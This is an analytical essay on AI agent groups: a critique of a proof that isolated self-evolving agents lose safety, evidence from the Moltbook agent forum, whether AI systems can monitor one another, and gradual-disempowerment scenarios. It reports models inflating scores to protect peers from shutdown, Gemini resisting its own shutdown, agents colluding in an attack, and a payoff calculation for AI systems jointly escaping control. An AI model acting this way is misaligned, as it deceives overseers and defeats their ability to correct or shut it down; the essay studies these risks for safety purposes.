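In February 2026 Wang and colleagues claimed to have proved, in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, that a group of AI agents cannot evolve continuously, stay completely isolated from people and keep its original level of safety all at the same time. They call this the self-evolution trilemma. If they are right, the loss of safety that researchers have measured in self-changing agents is unavoidable in a closed group, however well it is designed. But the proof assumes most of the decline it is meant to show, and no step depends on the agents interacting.

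### A measure that counts narrowness as danger

Let π* be the probabilities with which an ideally safe system would give each possible output, and let P_t be the group's actual probabilities after t rounds of learning from itself. Wang and colleagues measure how unsafe the group is by the divergence between the two:

D(π*‖P_t) = Σ π*(z) × ln(π*(z) / P_t(z)),

where the sum runs over all outputs z. The divergence is zero if the group behaves exactly like the ideal system, and it grows as the group neglects outputs that the ideal system would give.

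Suppose users report chest pain. The ideal system tells half of them to call an ambulance and half to go straight to hospital, and it never tells anyone to ignore the pain. Three groups of agents might compare with it as follows.

| Group | "Call an ambulance" | "Go to hospital" | "Ignore it" | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the ideal | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Often harmful | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.69 |
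| Harmless but narrow | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1.61 |

The group that never gives the harmful answer scores as more than twice as unsafe as the group that gives it half the time. When the ideal system never does harm, the divergence is the sum of two parts. One is ln(1/q), where q is the share of the group's answers that are safe, and the other measures how far the mix of safe answers differs from the ideal mix. Wang and colleagues count an increase in either part as a loss of safety. Sending nearly everyone by ambulance may be a fault, but it isn't what people usually fear from self-evolving AI.

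### Information that cannot grow need not shrink

The proof defines isolation to mean that each version of the group learns about safety only through the version before it. Wang and colleagues then apply a standard theorem, the data processing inequality:

I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t).

Here Θ_t stands for the group's parameters in round t, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An isolated group cannot recover information about human values once it has lost it, just as a photocopy of a photocopy cannot restore a word that the first copy lost.

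But the inequality allows the two sides to be equal in every round, in which case no information is lost. It therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that information about safety "inevitably decays".

The inequality may not apply. If π* is one fixed distribution, there is no uncertainty about it, so its mutual information with anything is zero and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0. It is informative only if π* could have been different, for example if it is one of several sets of values that people might have held.

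A group's behaviour also depends on how it uses its information. An agent could store a complete description of what people consider safe and still break every rule in it. A group could also become safer by working out what its principles imply for a case they don't mention. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related point about learning in general. AlphaZero learned strong strategies by playing games against itself, even though the data processing inequality seems to imply that a model gains nothing from data it generates itself. The rules of a game determine which moves are good, but a player with limited computing power still has to find them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains that the inequality sets an upper limit on information but does not predict which procedure will discover something useful.

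### Rare safe behaviour and the missing samples

The second half of the argument is more concrete. In each round the group learns from a finite sample of its own outputs, and a rare behaviour may not be in the sample. If the behaviour has probability p and the sample contains N outputs, the chance of missing it is (1 − p)^N. Suppose one answer in 1,000 warns a user that two particular medicines are dangerous together. A sample of 1,000 answers will contain no such warning with probability

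0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the probability stayed the same for 20 rounds, the warning would be missing from about seven of them. The data from those rounds would include nothing that directly trains the agents to keep giving it. This is a problem because safety often depends on what a system does in unusual situations.

Still, a model does not necessarily forget what one sample leaves out. To get from absence to loss, the proof uses its Assumption 2.2. If a behaviour A and everything similar to it are missing from a round, then on average

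P_{t+1}(A) ≤ (1 − η) × P_t(A) + r_N,

where η is a number between 0 and 1 and r_N is an error term. With η = 0.1 and no error, each missed round makes the warning at least 10 per cent rarer. The decay is thus largely an assumption, and it covers only the rounds in which the warning is missing. In the other 63 per cent of rounds the warning could become more common, and an average gain of about 6 per cent in those rounds would cancel the losses. The theorem sets no limit on such gains.

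The assumption also requires that the sample contain nothing similar to the warning. If warnings about dangerous combinations of medicines make up 1 per cent of answers, a sample of 1,000 will contain none in only about one in 23,000 rounds. How much a model learns from similar cases is an empirical question. The experiments with insecure code suggest that training can affect behaviour very unlike the training examples, though the effect in those experiments was harmful.

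The theorem also applies only to a group that has already moved far from the ideal system. It assumes that the ideal system shows a safe behaviour reasonably often, but that the group has almost stopped showing it or anything like it. The theorem does not explain how the group got there. The paper's corollary is accordingly milder than its abstract. In the corollary, isolated self-evolution "typically" makes a group less safe, whereas in the abstract it is impossible for the group to stay safe.

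Rare harmful behaviour can be missing from a sample just as easily as rare safe behaviour. If the group recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers, that advice will also be missing from 37 per cent of samples, and by the same assumption it will fade. The group might then become blander and do less harm. Which effect is larger depends on the group's rare behaviours, which the argument does not specify.

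None of these steps depends on the number of agents. They would apply equally to one agent that trained on its own outputs, so even a sound version of the proof would show a danger of closed self-training without showing that interaction increases that danger.

### Twenty rounds with a small model

Wang and colleagues also tested two self-evolving systems built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the reinforcement-learning version, one agent wrote questions, another trained on them, and the results were fed back to the first agent. In the memory version, one agent in each round discussed a topic with all the others, and a summary was saved to a memory store.

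The researchers tested both systems over 20 rounds, using 50 harmful requests combined with an automatic attack that searches for text to get past a model's refusals. In the reinforcement-learning version, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). The model also did worse on an 817-question test of truthfulness. In the memory version, resistance to the attack fell more slowly but truthfulness fell faster.

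The starting score of 3.6 is above the middle of the scale, so the attack was already drawing fairly harmful replies. The half-point rise is an eighth of the scale's range. It shows that the model became somewhat easier to misuse, which is different from agents turning harmful without an attacker.

The experiment has no control that separates the effects of interaction from those of self-training. For the reinforcement-learning version, the researchers could have trained the answering agent for the same number of rounds on a fixed set of questions written by people. For the memory version, they could have had one agent summarise its own notes 20 times. Comparing the agents with a frozen copy, as in *SEABench*, would help show that the changes caused the decline, but not whether a group declines faster than one agent.

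It is also uncertain how isolated the systems were, because the designs they were based on rely on outside help. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), the basis for the reinforcement-learning version, has both agents use an external search engine. The questioner is rewarded most for questions that are hard but not impossible. Its difficulty reward is 1 if the other agent answers correctly once in five attempts, 0.25 if it does so four times, and zero if it gets none or all five right. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this method scored 0.326 on average, against 0.327 for a search agent trained on human-made questions and answers. But the reward does not depend on safety, so it gives the agents no incentive to preserve it.

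The memory version follows *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a single agent that draws lessons from its past attempts. That agent can look up facts in an external knowledge base and is rewarded in training for matching known correct answers. If Wang and colleagues kept such outside sources, their groups were not isolated. If they removed these sources, the agents had little way to find out when they were wrong, and a decline in truthfulness would be unsurprising.

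The experiment is also a poor test of the proof's mechanism. The proof applies to a model that adjusts itself to make its sampled outputs more likely, whereas *Dr. Zero* trains agents by reward and penalises them for drifting too far from a reference version. A decline under that kind of training could have many causes besides samples that miss rare safe answers.

### Moltbook as evidence

The paper's third kind of evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in late January 2026, where AI agents could post, comment and vote while people watched. Within days it was famous for agents that discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and called for the end of humanity. AI Safety Newsletter's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* describes an agent with the goal "save the environment" that spammed other agents with advice and allegedly locked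 its owner out of his accounts. The newsletter adds that it is often unclear whether such behaviour came from an agent, a prankster or a person's deliberate prompt.

Unsafe posts on Moltbook cannot confirm the theorem, because the proof's central condition is isolation and people were involved in the site throughout. Wang and colleagues treat Moltbook as a closed group of agents without human feedback, and read several of its threads as signs of the decay they predict. But according to *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's account of the site's exposed database, about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could publish a post in an agent's name with a simple web request, and the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI. Wiz's researchers were also able to edit a live post.

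### How much of Moltbook did people write?

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, at least four hours apart for Moltbook, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. This ratio is about 0.18 for gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, and 1.3 for gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

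Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were classified as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as influenced by people and 29.9 per cent as unclear. The remaining accounts, 82 per cent of the total, had posted too little to classify. None of six famous topics, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to people, began with a clearly autonomous account.

This makes one of Wang's main examples look especially doubtful. An account named WinWard posted a call to "Wake the Machine", and other agents praised it. Wang and colleagues call the thread a "sycophancy loop", in which agents endorse whatever another agent says. Li found that WinWard was one of four accounts that together wrote about 32 per cent of the comments collected by 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one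 person probably controlled all four, although their comments varied enough that there could have been several operators.

The percentages are less certain than the case of WinWard. Li had no posts of known origin to check against. An agent's timing may be irregular because of its settings or a faulty connection, and a person can schedule prompts at regular times. The main check on the method was a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours. Li infers that agents with attentive owners returned first, because owners had to log their agents in again. But this conflicts with his explanation for a later rise in regular accounts, which is that they needed no manual reconnection and resumed before people did.

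Li's second test compares how common each topic was before and after the shutdown. Hostile posts about people fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent, which he attributes to the absence of human prompts. But the phrase "my human", which the site's own instructions suggested to agents, also fell, from 17.2 to 4.4 per cent, so a topic can evidently decline after a shutdown for reasons other than missing human prompts. Claims about a secret language fell least, from 0.75 to 0.48 per cent. Li leaves their origin open, which matters for another of Wang's examples, in which agents discussed a compact language of 256 symbols that people would find hard to read.

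Other studies support the general point without confirming Li's percentages. Myers (2026), in *Interaction-emergent risks in closed multi-agent systems*, looked at 35 papers about Moltbook and noted that the 54.8 per cent figure comes from a single source, which the others cite but do not replicate. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes. That suggests automation, but the study did not verify that the accounts were non-human or compare them with people on a similar site. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that its results are not clean evidence about independent agents.

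The division between human and autonomous posts may be too sharp. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, after which the agent may post without further prompting. Users interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) mostly influenced their agents through such material and constraints, and seldom through individual posts. One user's agent described the arrangement as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". Such an agent might post at regular intervals and still express its owner's ideas.

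### What the replies show

Even when a person posts something dangerous, agents that applaud it have failed to object, so some of the threads started by people could be relevant to how agents influence one another. But Wang and colleagues picked a handful of examples from a site with hundreds of thousands of posts, and they don't report how often agents agreed, objected or said nothing.

Some of the examples are also less alarming than their labels. In what the paper calls a collusion attack, an agent posted what looked like a secret access key as a joke. Other agents joked along, but they also rightly warned against using the key and recommended replacing it at once. In another case, a user urged AIs to overthrow humanity, and an agent kept answering with the same irrelevant compliment about "insightful architecture". The agent looks like an ordinary spam program and posed little danger.

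Moltbook also had few of the long exchanges in which agents could weaken one another's safeguards. In Li's data, 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post, not to another comment. When an agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated in only about 1 per cent of cases.

Wang and colleagues explain the threads by analogy with thermodynamics, in which agreeing with others takes less "energy" than refusing, but they did not measure this energy. A language model does roughly the same computation for each word whether it agrees or objects, and a short refusal takes fewer words than a detailed plan. Research on conformity among agents explains agreement better because it compares how the same agents answer alone and in a group.

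### Later work and proposed remedies

No direct rebuttal of the proof seems to have appeared by November 2026. Myers adopts one of the proof's ideas, "consensus hallucination", in which a group settles on a belief that is internally consistent but no longer matches reality, and argues that tests of single agents cannot detect it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) leaves open the question of how a system can stay safe while it keeps improving itself. It also lists problems that the proof does not address, such as changes that are safe individually but unsafe in combination, and safety judges that evolve along with the systems they assess.

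Wang and colleagues suggest four remedies, which they have not tested:

- An outside checker, either a set of rules or a person, removes unsafe material before the agents learn from it.
- The developer regularly compares the group with the original model and restores an earlier version if it has drifted too far.
- More randomness in the agents' outputs, or some real-world data, keeps the group from narrowing.
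- Agents delete old or unsafe memories.

Human review and fresh data end the group's isolation, so the proof no longer applies. Even a little outside data could solve the sampling problem for a known danger. For example, a developer could add ten checked examples of the medicine warning to every round, so that it never goes missing. More randomness might backfire, because it can make rare harmful answers more common as well as rare safe ones.

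Comparing the agents with the original model needs no new human input, because the developer can store a copy in advance. If an automatic system could reliably restore that copy, an isolated group might stay close to its original level of safety. Wang and colleagues could reply that a group that keeps returning to an earlier version has given up continuous evolution. But the group could keep any change that passed the comparison, so the choice is less stark than the trilemma implies.

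How well this works depends on the check. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. If the gate always wrongly accepts 1 per cent of dangerous changes, they will keep getting through as more are proposed. The total risk over an unlimited number of changes stays bounded only if the error rate keeps falling. If the rate were 1 per cent divided by n² for the nth dangerous proposal, the expected number of dangerous changes accepted would never reach 0.02. The paper proves that a gate that only classifies changes as safe or dangerous must also reject useful changes to be this strict, while a gate that verifies each change can let useful ones accumulate steadily. Safe self-improvement is therefore possible under some conditions, which concern the quality of the check rather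 than the number of agents.

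## Could several AI systems keep one another in check?

Several AI systems can restrain one another if they make different mistakes and at least one of them alerts a person when another misbehaves. Today's models meet both conditions poorly. The most capable ones share many of their errors, and in staged tests models have protected one another from being shut down. But hardly any of this evidence comes from groups of models chosen for their differences, and such groups might do better.

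### Why many systems might be safer than one

Suppose a city uses AI to run its power supply, payments and hospitals. If one system runs all three and turns against its operators, the city has nothing of similar ability to use against it. When three systems from different suppliers each run one service, a rogue system controls only part of the city, and the other two can help contain it. On a larger scale, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the computer chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping access to the most advanced AI open to many parties.

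Rivalry can also help. A developer can reward one system for finding faults in another's work, and a company that wants a competitor's customers has a reason to look for faults in the competitor's systems. Systems that work together also usually exchange messages that people can read. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents' messages helped investigators work out how the group had organised itself. But such messages can help prevent an attack only if someone reads them in time, and OpenAI noticed the July attack too late.

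A plan is also harder to keep secret in a large group. If each of n agents independently has a 5 per cent chance of alerting a person, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36 per cent for 20 agents and 0.6 per cent for 100. But if the 100 agents are copies that all make the same decision, the chance of silence is still 95 per cent, the same as for one agent.

### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

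An old objection to using AI systems to check other AI systems is that the systems would collude against the people relying on them. Drexler, who proposed building general capability out of bounded services, thinks developers can easily prevent this. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and a later version of his argument, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds restricted communication to the list. The July attack met nearly all the conditions that make collusion easier.

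| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many | About 1,200 used the message board |
| It works even if some refuse | It fails unless all take part | It worked although some refused |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They differ in history, role and aims | About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on one model |
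| They can communicate freely | They have only a few limited channels | They shared a message board |
| They decide repeatedly and see what others do | Each decides once and sees little | They posted for days where others could read it |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack this knowledge | They could learn most of it from the board |

Drexler's list would have led people to expect trouble in such a group, so the attack doesn't refute him. But it does cast doubt on his belief that developers will tend to create the safer conditions anyway. He expects them to do so for practical reasons: several different systems produce better proposals than one, varied critics find more faults and any one of them could expose a deception, and a system that starts each job without memories of the last gives more consistent results. But companies also have practical reasons to run many copies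 of their best model and to let agents keep memories, and limits on communication can fail, as they did in July.

The argument also rests on assumptions that fit today's agents badly. Drexler writes about systems that answer questions, and he assumes that people can control what information reaches them. The city's planners could use some of these systems to propose designs for a hospital and others to criticise them, then choose a design themselves. But an agent that works for days with access to the internet may find out for itself which other agents are running and what goals they are pursuing.

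A deeper objection is that very capable systems might cooperate without exchanging messages, because each can predict what the others will do. For example, two systems with different aims might each value getting its own way at 1 and being switched off at 0. If they escape human control together and then have equal chances of prevailing over each other, each can expect 0.5, which both would prefer to being switched off. The incentive to cooperate disappears only if their aims are exactly opposed, so that a win for one is worth −1 to the other and the average is zero.

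That calculation leaves out the risk of being reported. Suppose a system that behaves well can expect 0.3 from staying in use, and one that joins a failed escape gets nothing. Joining is then the better choice only if the escape has more than a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If success depends on the silence of 19 other systems that decide independently, each must have a more than 97 per cent chance of staying silent. Copies of one model might be that sure of one another, but systems with different training and opposed jobs probably would not be, unless they were extremely good at predicting one another.

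Drexler similarly replies that systems clever enough to infer that others like them exist would also infer that there are judges and competitors unlike them, and would see that collusion was risky. He agrees with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the case for robust collusion depends on assumptions that nobody has spelled out. The same is partly true of the case against it, because nobody has shown how different the systems need to be to prevent it.

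### Three reviewers with a shared blind spot

Systems with no wish to collude can still fail together by overlooking the same fault. Suppose the hospital has three AI reviewers check its prescriptions, and each misses 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. If they miss them independently, all three miss the same one with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a rare drug that none of them knows about. This covers 5 per cent of the dangerous prescriptions, and all three reviewers miss every one of them. Each reviewer also misses another 5 per cent, independently of the others, from the remaining 95 per cent. The chance that all three miss a dangerous prescription is then

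0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, 50 get past all three reviewers instead of one. The second and third reviewers have only halved the number that the first would have missed alone, and a hundred more of the same kind could not bring it below 50.

The result can be compared with real models by using the correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. Here it is about 0.47. With n reviewers and an average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent reviewers that would provide as much information:

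n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

For the hospital this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.47), or about 1.5.

### How similar are the errors of different models?

Among the leading models of 2026, the correlation seems higher than in the hospital example. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than one judge. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the vote was right 68 per cent of the time, slightly worse than the average judge's 71 per cent.

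Using models from different companies did not solve the problem. The correlation between leading models from different companies averaged 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Kim, Garg and colleagues had already found a similar pattern across more than 350 models (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

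This makes it harder to rely on strong models to watch other strong models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they grow more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Kim and colleagues suggest that this can happen because a judge marks another model's wrong answer as correct when it would give the same answer itself, and so overrates models weaker than itself.

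Part of the correlation could come from mistakes in the tests' answer key. If 3 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, three accurate judges will all be marked wrong on those questions, which would account for more than a third of an 8 per cent error rate. Hossain and colleagues added random mistakes to the key and found that the correlation among ten weaker judges barely changed. But these judges made so many errors of their own that a few mistakes in the key would affect their results much less than those of the leading models.

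Adding judges helps little once they share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average. At the average correlation of 0.39, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. On two other question sets, the best single model beat the panel's vote by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. These questions were often ambiguous, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority.

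Asking one model the same question many times is no substitute for asking different models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. On difficult science questions where at least 80 per cent of its answers agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time.

Some combinations do much better. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, so the small models often got different questions wrong. Adding five of them to six leading models made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models were also wrong about a third of the time. If the hospital stopped every prescription that any reviewer objected to, such models would catch some dangers that the better ones miss, but they would also raise many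 false alarms.

Comparing models' writing may also show in advance which ones are less likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. For each pair of models, they measured how much space a compression program saved by storing their answers together. The program saves more when the texts have patterns in common. They then gave the models ten unrelated tests. Shared failure beyond what chance would produce was 48 per cent lower in the pairs whose texts differed most than in the pairs whose texts differed least. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared failure. The study did not test whether a group of models chosen in this way would be safer.

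All these studies concern questions with a preferred answer. Models may be better or worse at recognising that another agent is misbehaving than at answering such questions, and the errors they share on science questions may differ from those they share when monitoring an agent.

### Do models report one another?

A reviewer that notices a fault also has to report it truthfully. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that researchers at two University of California campuses tested seven leading models in scenarios about a fictional company. One model had to assess another or manage its files, and doing the job properly would lead to the other's shutdown. All seven protected the other model at significant rates without being asked, for example by inflating its score. They did this more often for a model they had worked well with, but also for some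 that had been uncooperative.

In the study, Gemini 3 Pro prevented its own shutdown in 1 per cent of trials when it was alone and in 31 per cent when it knew of another model. The task was otherwise similar, so the second model's presence seems to have made Gemini harder to control. Such comparisons are rare in this field.

One of the seven, Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly refused the job openly and called the shutdown unethical. An open refusal still obstructs the operator, but it is much less dangerous than a false score because a person can see it and reassign the job.

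It is unclear why the models behaved this way. Kahn also reports that Google DeepMind researchers traced earlier findings of self-preservation largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the California study, said her team's prompts contained no such language. The models may still have been playing a role, or applying a rule against harm too broadly. Her team had not tested whether the models would do the same for a human employee who was about to lose a job. If they would, the problem would be a general reluctance to do harm rather than loyalty among AI systems.

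There is very little evidence about AI models reporting one another to a person. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) identifies perhaps one article that really deals with enabling AI to blow the whistle. It also points out that whistleblowing means breaking a rule, so it is not always desirable. If an agent misunderstands a company's files and sends them to a regulator, its owner has lost control of it.

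Evidence from other experiments and incidents is mixed. In July 2026 none of the agents in the transcripts alerted a person. But in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, one agent warned another about a suspicious request, and Anthropic's feuding agents often asked for a person to step in once they had agreed a truce. So models can raise an alarm, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do when another model is at fault.

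### Does competition weaken restraint?

Rival systems usually belong to rival companies, and each company may cut its testing short to release first. In *Paths to failure*, O'Connell, von Wendt and colleagues (2023) argue that this competition will lead people to hand more and more control to AI. They also doubt that a balance between rivals could last. Their "singleton attractor hypothesis" is that a world with many advanced AI systems will eventually come under the control of one.

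They reason that systems which improve themselves will do so at different speeds. If one doubles its ability every four months and another every five, the first will be eight times as capable as the second after five years. They think it would then gain nothing from cooperating with the second, because it could acquire any skill the second has.

Neither step is certain. A slower company may catch up by copying its rival's discoveries or hiring its staff. And a system that is better at everything can still gain from trade. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still benefits from hiring one, because it frees her time for surgery. However, a much stronger system might find it easier to take what it wants than to trade for it. *Paths to failure* cites the history of humans and other species as further evidence, but this is suggestive at best. The paper also describes its map of scenarios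 as preliminary.

Drexler disputes the link between speed and carelessness. He argues that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loops, so oversight need not slow it down. But he expects faster progress to create more opportunities for bad choices, and he treats products that act in the world as a separate concern.

The benefits of variety don't depend on a race between developers. A single company can get them by using several different models to check one another's work, and companies can still race if each has only one model. A policy that slows the race could therefore preserve variety, but breaking up a leading developer might increase both variety and racing.

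### Is one highly capable agent the larger danger?

Some people would say that the number of agents doesn't matter, because a system far more capable than everything around it could defeat a hundred watchers as easily as one. In the hospital example, the reviewers would all miss its best plans because none of them could understand what it was doing. If together they can recognise only 60 per cent of its harmful plans, at least 40 per cent will get through, however many reviewers there are and however much they differ.

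Weaker AI systems may still be able to check a stronger one, because checking a plan is often easier than coming up with it. A student who could never have found a proof may be able to follow it and spot an error. The same may be true of a computer program with good documentation, but probably not of a business strategy whose effects take years to appear. How much protection weaker systems give therefore depends on the kind of plan as well as the gap in ability.

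*Paths to failure* treats any number of AI systems as one if they all pursue the same aims. By that definition, a thousand copies of a model may be closer to one very capable agent than to a group of rivals, and would then do little to restrain one another.

An experiment could test this view against the case for mutual restraint. Researchers would give the same capable agent a task with a tempting but harmful shortcut, and vary only which other agents, if any, worked alongside it. In every setting, each agent would have an easy way to alert a person. The researchers would then count how often the harm occurred.

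| The capable agent works | Prediction if systems restrain one another | Prediction if the most capable agent decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | Little or no less harm than alone | About as much harm as alone |
| With different models of similar ability | Much less harm | About as much harm as alone |
| With different, much weaker models | Somewhat less harm, if they can follow its plans | About as much harm as alone |

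The second row is the most informative because the two views differ most there. If harm increased in that row, both views would be wrong, and the result would support the claim that interaction adds to the risk even for varied groups. Real incidents could add evidence if companies recorded whether a person, an ordinary alarm or another AI system first detected the problem.

A laboratory experiment can't show whether competition makes companies careless. Someone would have to compare how long developers test their models when a rival is close to a release and when none is. If competition does make companies careless, the tests should be shorter when a rival is close. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a company with strong rivals will sometimes stop, but it came after a series of public failures, when carrying on might have harmed the company more than the delay did.

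## Could people lose control to many AI systems though none of them rebels?

People could gradually lose control without any AI system attacking or escaping. In the best-known scenarios, companies and governments hand decisions to AI because their rivals do, and later find that they cannot take back control. The main dispute is whether this could happen even if every system served its user well.

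### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano described an early version of this scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well when a machine can measure success quickly. A program can learn which messages persuade a voter by sending thousands of them, but it can't learn this way whether the voter will be happy with their choice in ten years. Christiano expects AI to make society ever better at reaching measurable goals that only resemble what people want.

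One of his examples is crime. Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 600 of them. A program that prevents 100 crimes lowers the number of reports to 540. Another program prevents none but makes reporting so tedious that victims report only 500. If the town judges the programs by reported crime, it will keep the second one.

Residents could spot the trick and switch to a survey of victims, but the next program might learn to influence the survey. Christiano thinks such repairs will work for a while, but that the systems will eventually become too complex for people to repair unaided. People will then rely on more AI that also pursues something measurable. Meanwhile, many people may be getting richer, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

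His second scenario does end in a rebellion of sorts. Training may produce systems that seek influence, because a system with that aim has good reason to score well. Such systems would behave well as long as people could replace them. But society might gradually come to rely so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a widespread failure. A war or a serious cyberattack could then make many of these systems fail or turn against people at about the same time, causing a sudden loss of control.

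A comment on the debate is titled *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. The systems in that first scenario run companies and shape laws, so the scenario is not an argument against a program like AlphaFold.

### The production web

Christiano's scenarios assume that researchers fail to align AI with what its users intend. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, puts more weight on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, software companies sell an assistant that recommends business decisions, and managers soon let it run their staff. Firms that automate less fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, utilities and other industries begin to trade mainly with one another because those deals close faster. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

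For years the web of companies supplies people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to convince a court that it does any harm. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

Critch then varies the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules relax them to avoid falling behind. He uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier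 to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one person away.

If Critch is right, shutting down or correcting one company's AI would achieve little, because a competitor would take over its role. Something similar happened on a small scale when researchers forced one of two pricing programs to charge less. Both prices climbed back within a few periods. But Critch's story is fiction, and he wrote every version of it, so the fact that they all end the same way is weak evidence.

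### Harm without a culprit

In *TASRA*, Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) include such cases in a classification of risks to whole societies. They ask whose actions led to a harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. One of their six types of risk, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible. Their real-world example is the flash crash of 2010. The other five types depend on what the makers of a technology intended.

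They also invent an example with simpler technology. Employers use a program to predict whether a job applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same program, which leads them to suspect and arrest more unemployed people. Those arrests then raise the program's estimates of how likely such people are to be arrested. This harm comes from one fairly specialised program with many users, so it doesn't require several interacting AI systems.

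Critch and Russell compare the problem to lead in food. No single meal does noticeable harm, so diners can't protect themselves and a public body has to test the food. They want regulators to be able to examine how computer systems interact across companies, because auditing each company alone could miss the pattern.

### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a more general argument about economies, states and cultures. It has six steps.

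1. These institutions serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
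5. Trouble in one institution can make the others worse, for example when rich companies use their money to shape the law.
6. If the institutions all drift in this way, people may lose the ability to influence events, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

The need for human work gives people influence over their government. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to want a healthy and educated population. If it were funded mainly by taxes on the profits of AI companies, it would have less reason to care what the population wanted. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this influence because they have never seen a society without it.

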